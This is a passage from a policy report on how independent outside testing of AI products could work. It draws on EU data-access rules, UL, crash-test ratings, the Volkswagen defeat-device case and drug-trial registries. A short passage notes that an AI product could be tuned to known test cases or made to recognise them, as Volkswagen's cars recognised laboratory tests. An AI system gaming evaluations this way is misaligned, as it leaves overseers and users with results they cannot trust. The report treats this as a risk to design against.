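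Others have fared no better. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that no application for non-public data had yet succeeded, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request, which fits better with what Weller said. If Weller is right, this route had produced no published findings in almost eleven months.

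The route to public data has been in use longer, and researchers have had to fight for access. The Commission found that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) write in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X offered researchers no more than anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) stress in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling lets researchers sue in their own country.

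X then promised to change its terms of service to let eligible researchers scrape public data, and to give them free access to its API. The Commission accepted these commitments in July. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, cautions that few details are public and that researchers will have to apply to see whether anything has changed. For AI research, the change to the terms may matter more than the fine, because it shows that a regulator can overrule a contract that forbids research. American safe harbours rely on companies to allow the research voluntarily.

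It is less clear how much of this will apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users, and that whether it also covers conversations in which the chatbot doesn't search the web is unsettled. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. If it doesn't, a researcher could request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but perhaps not on the advice it gives to someone with chest pain.

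The right to public data may also be narrow, because conversations with a chatbot are private. A researcher could argue that sending a chatbot questions by script resembles the automated collection that X can no longer forbid, but nobody has been able to test that argument because ChatGPT's duties haven't begun.

### Opening usage records without exposing users

Strauss and colleagues argue that independent researchers need data from AI systems in use, because a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, the context and the product built around it. Companies could offer tiered access, with stricter conditions for more revealing data. For example, a company could publish monthly totals of the kinds of medical questions people ask. Vetted researchers could submit their own calculations for the company to run on its records, and see only the results. A few could read conversations with the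 names removed, on secure computers and for a stated purpose.

Companies object that researchers can't be trusted with such data. The Cambridge Analytica scandal gives this objection some support, because an academic's app collected information on millions of Facebook users and a political consultancy obtained it. Weller replied that the platforms that object regularly sell the same data. That is a fair answer to a social network, but a weaker one to a chatbot company that doesn't sell its users' conversations.

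A related dispute shows how regulators may weigh privacy. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, under a separate competition law (European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*). MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’* reports that Google had objected to the plan's "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". Google may be right about the protections, but if commercial rivals can have such records, it is harder to refuse them to vetted researchers who work under stricter security rules and have no product to sell.

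If the records reveal successful attacks on a chatbot's safeguards, researchers can withhold the method until the company has fixed the fault, as software testers customarily do.

If a company runs the calculations itself, readers have to trust that it used all the records. Researchers can check some of its results by asking users to donate their conversations. Volunteers are rarely typical users, and there will be far fewer of them than in the company's records, but the company doesn't control what they donate.

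Strict secrecy can also harm a researcher's career. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a team with access to platform data probably cannot share the data with anyone else, including its paper's reviewers. A conference may hesitate to accept results that others cannot reproduce, and some findings may be too sensitive for an ordinary journal article. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that universities and journals will need new forms of peer review for this work.

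## How did outside testing become normal for electrical goods and cars?

Anyone can buy a toaster or a car and test it, and no terms of service forbid overheating the toaster or crashing the car. Even so, outsiders did little of this testing until somebody had a reason to pay for it. In the United States, fire insurers paid for tests of electrical goods, and the government and car insurers paid for crash tests. A non-profit group funded the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud through a small contract.

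### Underwriters Laboratories

American cities began installing electric wiring in the late nineteenth century, and some of it started fires. Insurers paid for much of the damage. They hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, where many installations were new and unproven, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The fair ran without a major electrical fire.

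Two insurers' associations, the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, then supported a permanent laboratory, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* describes the original laboratory as one room above a fire-patrol station, with a bench, a table, some chairs and a few measuring devices that cost $350. Brady's *129 Years* dates Merrill's first signed test report to 24 March 1894.

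Insurers had a better reason to pay for tests than any of their customers had. A householder who bought one switch would gain little from testing it, but an insurer might insure thousands of buildings that used the same switch. The insurer could also act on a bad result by charging the owner more or refusing coverage.

Over several decades, manufacturers found it harder to sell untested goods. Cities wrote the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules first issued in 1897, into their building codes. Inspectors looked for equipment that a recognised laboratory had approved, and many shops refused to stock appliances without a laboratory's mark, such as UL's. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, was not created until 1971. It now keeps a list of several laboratories whose tests it accepts, including UL.

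Insurers no longer pay most of the cost. According to SuperMoney's *Underwriters Laboratories*, UL now relies on the fees that manufacturers pay for certification. It is therefore an example of the company-pays model and has the conflict of interest that comes with it.

UL's mark also gives shoppers less information than a published study would. If a heater fails, the maker can redesign it and try again without shoppers ever learning of the failure. The system works because shops and inspectors treat a missing mark as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyer treats a box of apples with no label. They don't need to know whether the maker failed the test or never applied. A similar mark for medical chatbots might keep the worst products out of hospitals, but patients still wouldn't know how often an approved chatbot misses an emergency.

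### Crash-test ratings

Crash tests let the public see bad results as well as good ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US government agency, began publishing results for new cars in 1979. It crashed the cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the test required by law, so that buyers could compare cars that had all met the minimum standard.

Car insurers pay for injuries and wrecked vehicles, so they also wanted to know which cars protected people best. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which introduced its own frontal test in 1995. Part of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the institute rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It normally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one or veto a poor rating.

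The ratings are useful only if they predict what happens on real roads. *Crash Tests are Good Predictor of what will Happen to Occupants* (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2004) describes how Institute researchers checked this against 12 years of federal records on fatal crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports that when two similar vehicles hit each other head-on, the odds of dying were about 74% lower for a driver in a car rated good than for one in a car rated poor. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between two rated vehicles, the difference was 34%, which could have been due to chance.

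By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in this test, so the results no longer helped buyers choose. The institute added a harder test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle and the number of vehicles in the crash, according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. People who choose safer cars may also differ in ways the researchers did not adjust for, such as how fast they drive, and the institute was evaluating its own test.

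Manufacturers redesigned their cars to earn better ratings. In the first two years of the institute's side-crash test, about a third of the vehicles rated good. Automotive Fleet later reported that 78% of the current designs the institute had tested rated good. No vehicle without side airbags for the head had ever earned a good rating, so manufacturers who wanted that rating had to fit them. Federal rules on side crashes also became stricter in this period, so the ratings were not the only cause of the improvement.

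Some carmakers improved only what the institute tested. Its harder frontal test struck the driver's side. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings in that test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and the institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

A test can also become too easy. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* reported that at least 75% of vehicles met the standard for a good rating on most measurements in the side test, yet the measurements were still correlated with drivers' risk of death. The institute could therefore encourage further improvement by raising the standard.

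### The Volkswagen emissions study

In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and help to form ozone. ICCT expected the cars it tested to meet the stricter American limits, and hoped to use the results to show European legislators that this was possible.

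It hired engineers at West Virginia University (WVU). *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,400. The work was harder than expected, and Dan Carder, who ran the university's emissions centre, had to find another $20,000 or $30,000 elsewhere, according to *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (The New York Times, 2016).

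No car maker paid for the study or had to approve it. The team had planned to test cars near the university but couldn't find any suitable diesels to rent. WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) describes how they went to southern California instead and got a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 from two rental agencies and a private owner. They fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment. Its batteries lasted only for short trips, so for long ones they bolted on hardware-shop petrol generators, which often broke down. Between March and May 2013 they drove the cars on five set routes and took the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, to Seattle and back.

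The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, let them test the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, on rollers that work like a treadmill. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these averages, in grams per kilometre:

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
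|---|---|---|---|
| Official test cycle, in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

On the mountain road, the Jetta emitted 35 times the NOx limit and nearly 70 times as much as in the laboratory. The BMW stayed fairly close to the limit on every route except the mountain road. The laboratory test includes a cold start, whereas the road tests started with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner on the road. The portable equipment could not explain the difference either, because its NOx reading was within 20% of the laboratory's when both measured the Passat on the rollers.

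Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might use its exhaust-cleaning fluid sparingly so drivers could refill it less often. They took the low laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended, and warned that three cars couldn't support conclusions about other models. ICCT (2014) soon combined their results with data on European cars, for a total of 15 vehicles and 97 trips.

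Marc Besch, one of the graduate students who had driven the cars, presented the findings at a conference in San Diego in March 2014. CARB officials in the audience took an interest, and the agency tested more Volkswagens, examined their computers and tricked the cars into behaving as if they were on the road. The cars polluted more with warm engines than with cold ones, the reverse of what normally happens. Volkswagen at first denied any problem, but in September 2015, 28 months after the road tests ended, its engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that switched on the full pollution controls only during a test.

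The laboratory test missed this because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would involve. Carder compared it to giving a student the exam questions in advance. The company later admitted in court documents that it had never expected anyone to test the cars on the road.

Regulators had seen similar tricks before. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1974 and settled for $120,000. In the late 1990s regulators found that six makers of truck engines had used software that made engines behave differently in the laboratory. A $1 billion settlement required those companies to study pollution on real roads. An EPA engineer, Leo Breton, had already built a portable system for measuring emissions in 1995, using borrowed and adapted parts and no official budget. Yet regulators kept relying on laboratory tests for cars.

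According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Volkswagen has put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion, DW reports. A German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). The EPA also began screening cars for defeat devices.

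The researchers became famous but gained little else. Time magazine named Carder one of the world's 100 most influential people in 2016. That July he told The New York Times that he still lost sleep over how to pay his staff. The university covered only a fraction of the centre's $1.5 million annual budget and was cutting its share. Volkswagen's settlement included $4.7 billion for clean-transport research and projects to offset the pollution, and Carder hoped to win a small part of it.

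Hemanth Kappanna, another of the graduate students, went to work for General Motors, which laid him off in 2019. He wondered whether the company had seen him as biased because of the Volkswagen study. General Motors denied that the layoff was related to emissions concerns, according to International Business Times, and no public evidence contradicts the denial.

The centre later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels. The company objected that a law firm representing plaintiffs appeared to have commissioned the tests, and that the centre refused to discuss its report (Automotive Testing Technology International carried the statement). The tests were independent in this report's sense because Fiat Chrysler had no control over them, but whoever pays for evidence in a lawsuit has a stake in the result.

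### Why some testing lasted

UL and IIHS began with money from insurers, who lose money when they don't know which products are dangerous. But dirty exhaust mostly harms people other than the buyer, and no insurer can trace an asthma bill to a particular car. Volkswagen drivers had powerful, economical cars and no way to notice the fraud. The Volkswagen study therefore depended on a single contract. Its findings might have remained an engineering puzzle about catalysts without CARB, a regulator with its own laboratory and legal powers.

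Car buyers can also compare the results easily. They can understand "good" and "poor" without knowing about crash forces, and the legal limit made it obvious that the Jetta's 1.5 grams per kilometre was far too much. No similar limit exists for the share of emergencies that a medical chatbot may miss. A hospital would need results for other chatbots, and for nurses who answer the same questions, to know what to do about ChatGPT Health's 52%.

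### Where AI products differ

Volkswagen sold Jettas with defeat devices from the 2009 to the 2015 model year, so the results from 2013 still mattered when regulators acted. AI products, by contrast, can change every week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. It also proposes thorough periodic reviews, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks in between. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or certify products, including UL Solutions, UL's commercial arm, so they may gain from more demand for audits.

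Repeating a behavioural study is also cheaper than repeating a crash test, which destroys a car. Someone retesting ChatGPT Health could reuse the original cases and the physicians' judgments of them. But Volkswagen's fraud shows the risk of relying on a test that the company knows in advance. A company could tune its chatbot to those cases or write software that recognises them. Testers would therefore need to keep some cases secret, replace them regularly and send them through ordinary user accounts.

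AI products also have far more uses than cars do. Cars can crash in many ways, but IIHS can concentrate on the kinds of crash that kill many people. A chatbot may get requests for anything from a recipe to advice about chest pain, and no single test can cover them all. Testers can instead rate one defined use, such as judging medical emergencies. That rating wouldn't show whether the chatbot invents legal citations, and the company might improve the rated use and neglect the others, as some car makers neglected the passenger's side.

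Harm is also harder to trace to an AI product than to a car. Federal records identify the vehicles in every fatal crash on public roads, so the institute could compare its ratings with deaths. If a chatbot tells someone with asthma to wait and she gets help too late, the hospital's records may not mention the chatbot, and she might have waited anyway. Without better records, researchers will struggle to show that chatbots with higher scores hurt fewer people, and insurers won't know which products raise their costs.

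Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers can exclude and to require audits when public bodies buy AI systems, so that more organisations have a financial reason to find out whether these systems cause harm. This could work for a hospital that gives patients a triage chatbot, because the hospital and its insurer may have to pay if the advice injures someone. It is less likely to work for misinformation because, as with diesel exhaust, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

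## How did medicine get companies to publish trial results?

Outsiders can crash-test any car they can afford to buy, but they rarely repeat a drug company's trials, because a trial needs hundreds of willing patients and doctors to treat them. For decades the companies also chose which of their results doctors would read, much as AI companies now choose what to publish from their own tests. Drug companies gradually lost part of that choice through a 1962 law on selling drugs, a rule that medical journals applied from 2005, and a 2007 law on publishing results.

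### What doctors and the regulator saw

In 1979 Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones. In his worst case, journals would contain only the 5% of studies that had found an effect by chance (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

Usually nobody can count the trials that go unpublished. Drugs sold in the United States are an exception because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, receives the plan of each trial before it starts. A company that wants approval for a drug must then give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, good or bad.

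Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients, then searched the journals for each trial (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2008).

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
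| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of the full set, including unpublished trials, to be positive.

The drugs also looked about 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) put the average benefit over placebo at 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, but doctors who relied on the journals had reason to expect more benefit than patients would get.

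The 2008 study couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the New England Journal of Medicine, said a third of the trials it published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials of Antidepressants*. That suggests a negative trial could get into a leading journal, but the journal's own staff did the count.

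Selective reporting wasn't limited to antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found it in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments. The problem also varied between drugs of the same kind. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published in a journal, while 67% of the bupropion trials were not.

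### Proof of effectiveness before sale

The FDA has these files largely because of a law Congress passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to show in well-controlled studies that it worked. Companies had an incentive to run these studies because they couldn't sell the drug without convincing trials.

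This law also closes the loophole that Matthews and Postlewaite found in disclosure rules. A drug company can't avoid bad news by not testing, because it can't sell a drug until it has tested it.

Under the law, however, the results went to the FDA, not to doctors. Outsiders who asked for them didn't always get everything. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request for the FDA's files on six antidepressants. The released documents omitted the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of these trials on a website run by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The files also left out trials run after a drug's approval.

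In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its letters explaining why it had refused to approve a drug. In the BioSpace article *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, an analyst said companies can no longer easily misrepresent why a drug was rejected, because the letter would contradict them. Other analysts said companies had become more forthcoming in their own announcements.

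### The journals' refusal

*In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by The Good Men Project, describes a case from the early 2000s. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts among them. The FDA later required its strongest warning on paroxetine and certain other antidepressants.

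The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies were quick to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but a positive paper in a leading journal helps sell a drug. When a trial begins, the company doesn't know whether the result will be positive, so it has to register every trial it might want to publish, which leaves a public record of the trial even if the result is disappointing.

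Registration also removes the uncertainty that lets companies benefit from staying silent in Dye's model. Once a registered trial has finished, everyone knows that the company has a result.

The rule was cheap and quick to introduce, but it has gaps. Turner and colleagues report that many journals that claim to support it still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. The rule also requires a company to register any trial it wants to publish, but doesn't oblige it to publish every trial it registers.

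### The law of 2007

Congress filled the second gap with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, must generally post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, which is normally when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The duty applies whether or not the FDA approves the product and whether the result is good or bad (*Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, The National Law Review, 2026). The law exempts the earliest trials of drugs and small feasibility studies of devices. The detailed rules took effect only in 2017.

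*FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* (Gottfried, 2026) lists what a sponsor must report in tables: how many people took part and what happened to them, their characteristics, the main and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the harmful events. A sponsor can report a result even if no journal editor finds it interesting. The incentive here is the threat of a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

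Turner and colleagues examined four newer antidepressants to see whether reporting had improved.

| | Approved 1987–2002 | Approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average benefit according to the FDA | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, whereas the 2008 study counted 3 of 36. By either count, accurate reporting of negative trials became much more common, though fewer than half were reported accurately. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from about 32% to about 21%, and it disappeared in an analysis limited to a narrower range of doses.

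Four drugs are a small sample, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced the improvement without any new rules. But of the 30 trials they list, all 22 with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one remained unpublished. All six were negative. Registration may have made companies publish, or the unpublished trials may date from before registration was common.

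### How a registry exposes a missing result

Suppose a registry lists March 2025 as the date a trial will finish. If no results have been posted by April 2026, anyone can see that they are missing and who was responsible for posting them, without a leak or a lawsuit.

The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* checks by computer whether trials have reported their results on time. The institute, part of the University of Oxford, built the site because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The site names overdue trials, ranks sponsors and calculates the fines that the US government could have imposed.

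A registry can also reveal that a result's meaning changed before publication. The FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative. They appeared in a journal only as a combined analysis, which departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. The disappointing separate results were on the fifth page of the results section and not in the summary. Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's own figures for the two trials and found a benefit of 0.10, small enough to be due to chance.

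*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* found that ten of 52 negative antidepressant trials were published as positive. The published papers left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. Readers couldn't have detected this without the FDA's reviews. A public entry that records the main outcome in advance gives them another way to check.

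### Compliance and fines

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The Oxford tracker's figure was 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trials to be published, blames the difference on the law, which it says is so badly written that officials have to study each trial's files to determine whether the trial is covered. Another analysis found that as many as 59% of trials had missed the deadline, but that includes trials that reported late.

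The FDA has never fined anyone for failing to report trial results, although the Oxford tracker estimates that it could have collected more than $120 billion. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that researchers had obtained 58 preliminary warnings that the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021, although thousands of trials were out of compliance. The agency's public table, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, listed only eight formal notices as of July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October.

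Yet the formal notices seem to work. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes the first, sent to Acceleron Pharma in 2021. The company had published its results behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the public registry only after the FDA threatened it with a fine. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed to meet its main goals, submitted its data within the 30 days its notice allowed. UAEM, a student-led group that campaigns for access to medicines, called the notices "highly successful in yielding compliance". But the FDA has sent only a handful, too few to show how a thousand sponsors would respond.

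In March 2026 it tried a cheaper approach, sending automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, had recommended this approach and expected hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had led a petition for fines, worried that it might be "more symbolic than substantive".

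Public lists of defaulters may raise compliance, but this is much less certain. Jennifer Miller, who runs a scorecard that ranks drug companies on transparency, told Healio in *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) that such initiatives had helped. Drug companies' odds of complying with the law were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. But Miller was judging her own kind of work, and her more recent research suggests that transparency may be getting worse.

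In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, who directed the FDA's drug centre, offers another explanation for the companies' better record. Large companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, whereas a professor may have nobody to do it. Tidmarsh had also co-authored a study which found that reporting improved after the 2017 rules, particularly in trials with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH can withhold grants from researchers who don't report, so the threat of losing money may have improved reporting more than the embarrassment of appearing on a list.

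UAEM asked the FDA to publicize its preliminary warnings more widely by posting them on a public dashboard (FDA, 2024), but the FDA declined. *Patients betrayed as FDA refuses to enforce clinical trial reporting law* (Bruckner) describes the FDA's reply as a flat refusal to enforce the law effectively.

### Harm that appears after approval

Even a complete set of published trials can miss a rare danger. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not occurring in a trial of that size, but it will affect about 100 people once a million have taken the drug.

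Drug trials can miss harms that appear when ordinary patients combine medicines and take them for years, partly because trials often exclude people whose other treatments might confuse the result. For example, cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug sold as Baycol, went on sale in the United States in the late 1990s. By the time Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle tissue. Twelve of those patients had also been taking another cholesterol drug, gemfibrozil.

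Regulators find such problems partly through reports from doctors, patients and companies. These reports are incomplete, and a report alone doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, so the FDA can also require a company to do another study after approval. In July 2026, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* described an analysis of drugs whose companies were required at approval to do such studies. The companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

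The arithmetic is similar for a chatbot. If it makes a dangerous error in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a test with 960 independent exchanges has about a 91% chance of missing it, while a million conversations a day would produce about 100 such errors. But a doctor who prescribes a drug knows what the patient is taking and can report a bad reaction, whereas only the company has a chatbot's conversations. Outside access to usage records is therefore more important for chatbots than access to equivalent records is for drugs.

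### What journals and conferences could do now

Journals and AI conferences could copy the 2005 rule without waiting for a law, by refusing to publish any test of a deployed AI system that wasn't preregistered. Preregistering a test means publicly recording its question and method before knowing the results. The rule should also apply to researchers outside the AI companies, since a university team that tests ten chatbots and reports only the worst result misleads readers too.

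Such a rule would have less power over AI companies than it had over drug makers. A developer can advertise a benchmark score the day it releases a model, and customers don't expect to read about it in a journal first. Medical products are the most promising exception, because hospitals are used to looking for published evidence. A company that wants a paper in a medical journal to help sell its triage chatbot would have to register its studies. Hospitals could add to the pressure by disregarding results from unregistered tests when they choose a product.

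Preregistration is also easier to fake in AI. A drug trial takes months or years and involves many hospitals, so a company would struggle to run one secretly and register it afterwards. But a team with a finished set of questions can test a chatbot in an afternoon, look at the answers and register its plan the next morning. A journal could make this harder by requiring studies to include some new questions, written by an outside group after registration.

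### A registry for AI evaluations

An AI registry could adapt much of what ClinicalTrials.gov records.

| Clinical trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Product, version, settings and dates of testing |
| Sponsor | Who runs the test, who pays, and who can stop publication |
| Participants | Number and source of the test cases or users |
| Main and secondary outcomes | The behaviours measured, the scoring rule, and which result counts as the main one |
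| Completion date | Date by which the results are due |
| Harmful events | Dangerous answers, including ones the test wasn't looking for |

For ChatGPT Health, a registry entry might define the main outcome as the share of emergencies that receive advice to wait, and fix the cases and the physicians' answers in advance. If OpenAI registered such a test and never posted a result, a hospital would know that the figure existed. Now, a missing result in a release report could mean that the developer got a bad result or never ran the test.

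Developers run so many small tests while training a model that a registry of all of them would be useless. A registry could instead cover tests of finished products for a short list of serious risks, along with any result the company uses in its advertising.

Researchers can already preregister a chatbot study on general sites such as the Open Science Framework, but doing so is voluntary and creates no legal duty to post the results. It is unclear whether a dedicated registry of AI evaluations was operating by late 2026, and none is known to have the legal backing of ClinicalTrials.gov.

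### Fast products and missing files

An AI registry would need shorter deadlines than medicine's because AI products change faster. A one-year deadline would be useless for a product that changes as quickly as GPT-5.5 did. Drug trials are slow mainly because patients take time to recruit and treat, but a chatbot test produces its data at once, so the registry could require results within two or three weeks. It could also keep one plan open across several versions, so readers would see whether the error rate rose or fell with each update.

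Medicine is also trying to shorten its reporting delays. The FDA (2026) announced in April that AstraZeneca and Amgen had each started a trial that sends safety signals and results to the agency while the trial is still running. The public doesn't receive this information, but the trials show that companies can report results before a study ends.

A more serious difficulty is that no public body has a complete list of the tests AI companies have run on their products. Turner and colleagues could count 23 unpublished trials because the FDA knew about all 74. An AI company could register its flattering tests and leave out the others, and nobody would know that any results were overdue.

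Journals got companies to list trials in a public registry without having access to the FDA's files. Companies registered trials because they might want to publish them later, and AI companies would have a similar reason if important customers ignored unregistered results. An embedded evaluator could also compare a company's internal records with the registry. But the FDA's files revealed the six unregistered antidepressant trials, and a registry alone would not have shown them.

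A registry would also leave the company in charge of most of the study. Posting results keeps a drug company from hiding the outcome, but the company still chooses the question, the patients and the comparison, and its sponsorship may influence what the trial finds.

The order of medicine's reforms matters. For 45 years before Congress made drug companies post results publicly, they had to prove that their products worked. A government that made AI companies publish their evaluations would likewise have to require them to run certain tests, such as measuring how often a medical chatbot misses an emergency, before selling a product for a particular use.

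## Can a study be trusted when the company pays for it?

A law can make a drug company post its trial results, but the company still pays for the trials. AI developers are starting to use a similar arrangement, in which they choose and pay an outside evaluator. Evidence from drug trials, credit ratings and pollution audits suggests that such payments bias findings, especially where a company can replace a strict tester with a lenient one. It also suggests that having someone else choose the tester and check the work can remedy this, even if the company still pays.

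### Who pays for outside work on AI in 2026

The table gives an example of each main kind of funder. The figures for the non-profits METR and Epoch AI come from their own statements (*Updates* and *Funders*, respectively), and the figure for the start-up Vals AI comes from CNBC (2026).

| Who pays | Amount, where known | Who chooses the question | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to METR, a non-profit evaluator | About $71 million in commitments, in the six months to August 2026 | METR | AI companies, for confidential evidence they supply |
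| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to the research group Epoch AI | $22.7 million for general support, October 2026 | Epoch AI | No known veto |
| British government, Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million in the first round, which opened in 2024 | Applicants, within the programme's themes | No known company veto |
| Investors in Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator | $40 million, August 2026 | Vals AI | Depends on its contracts |
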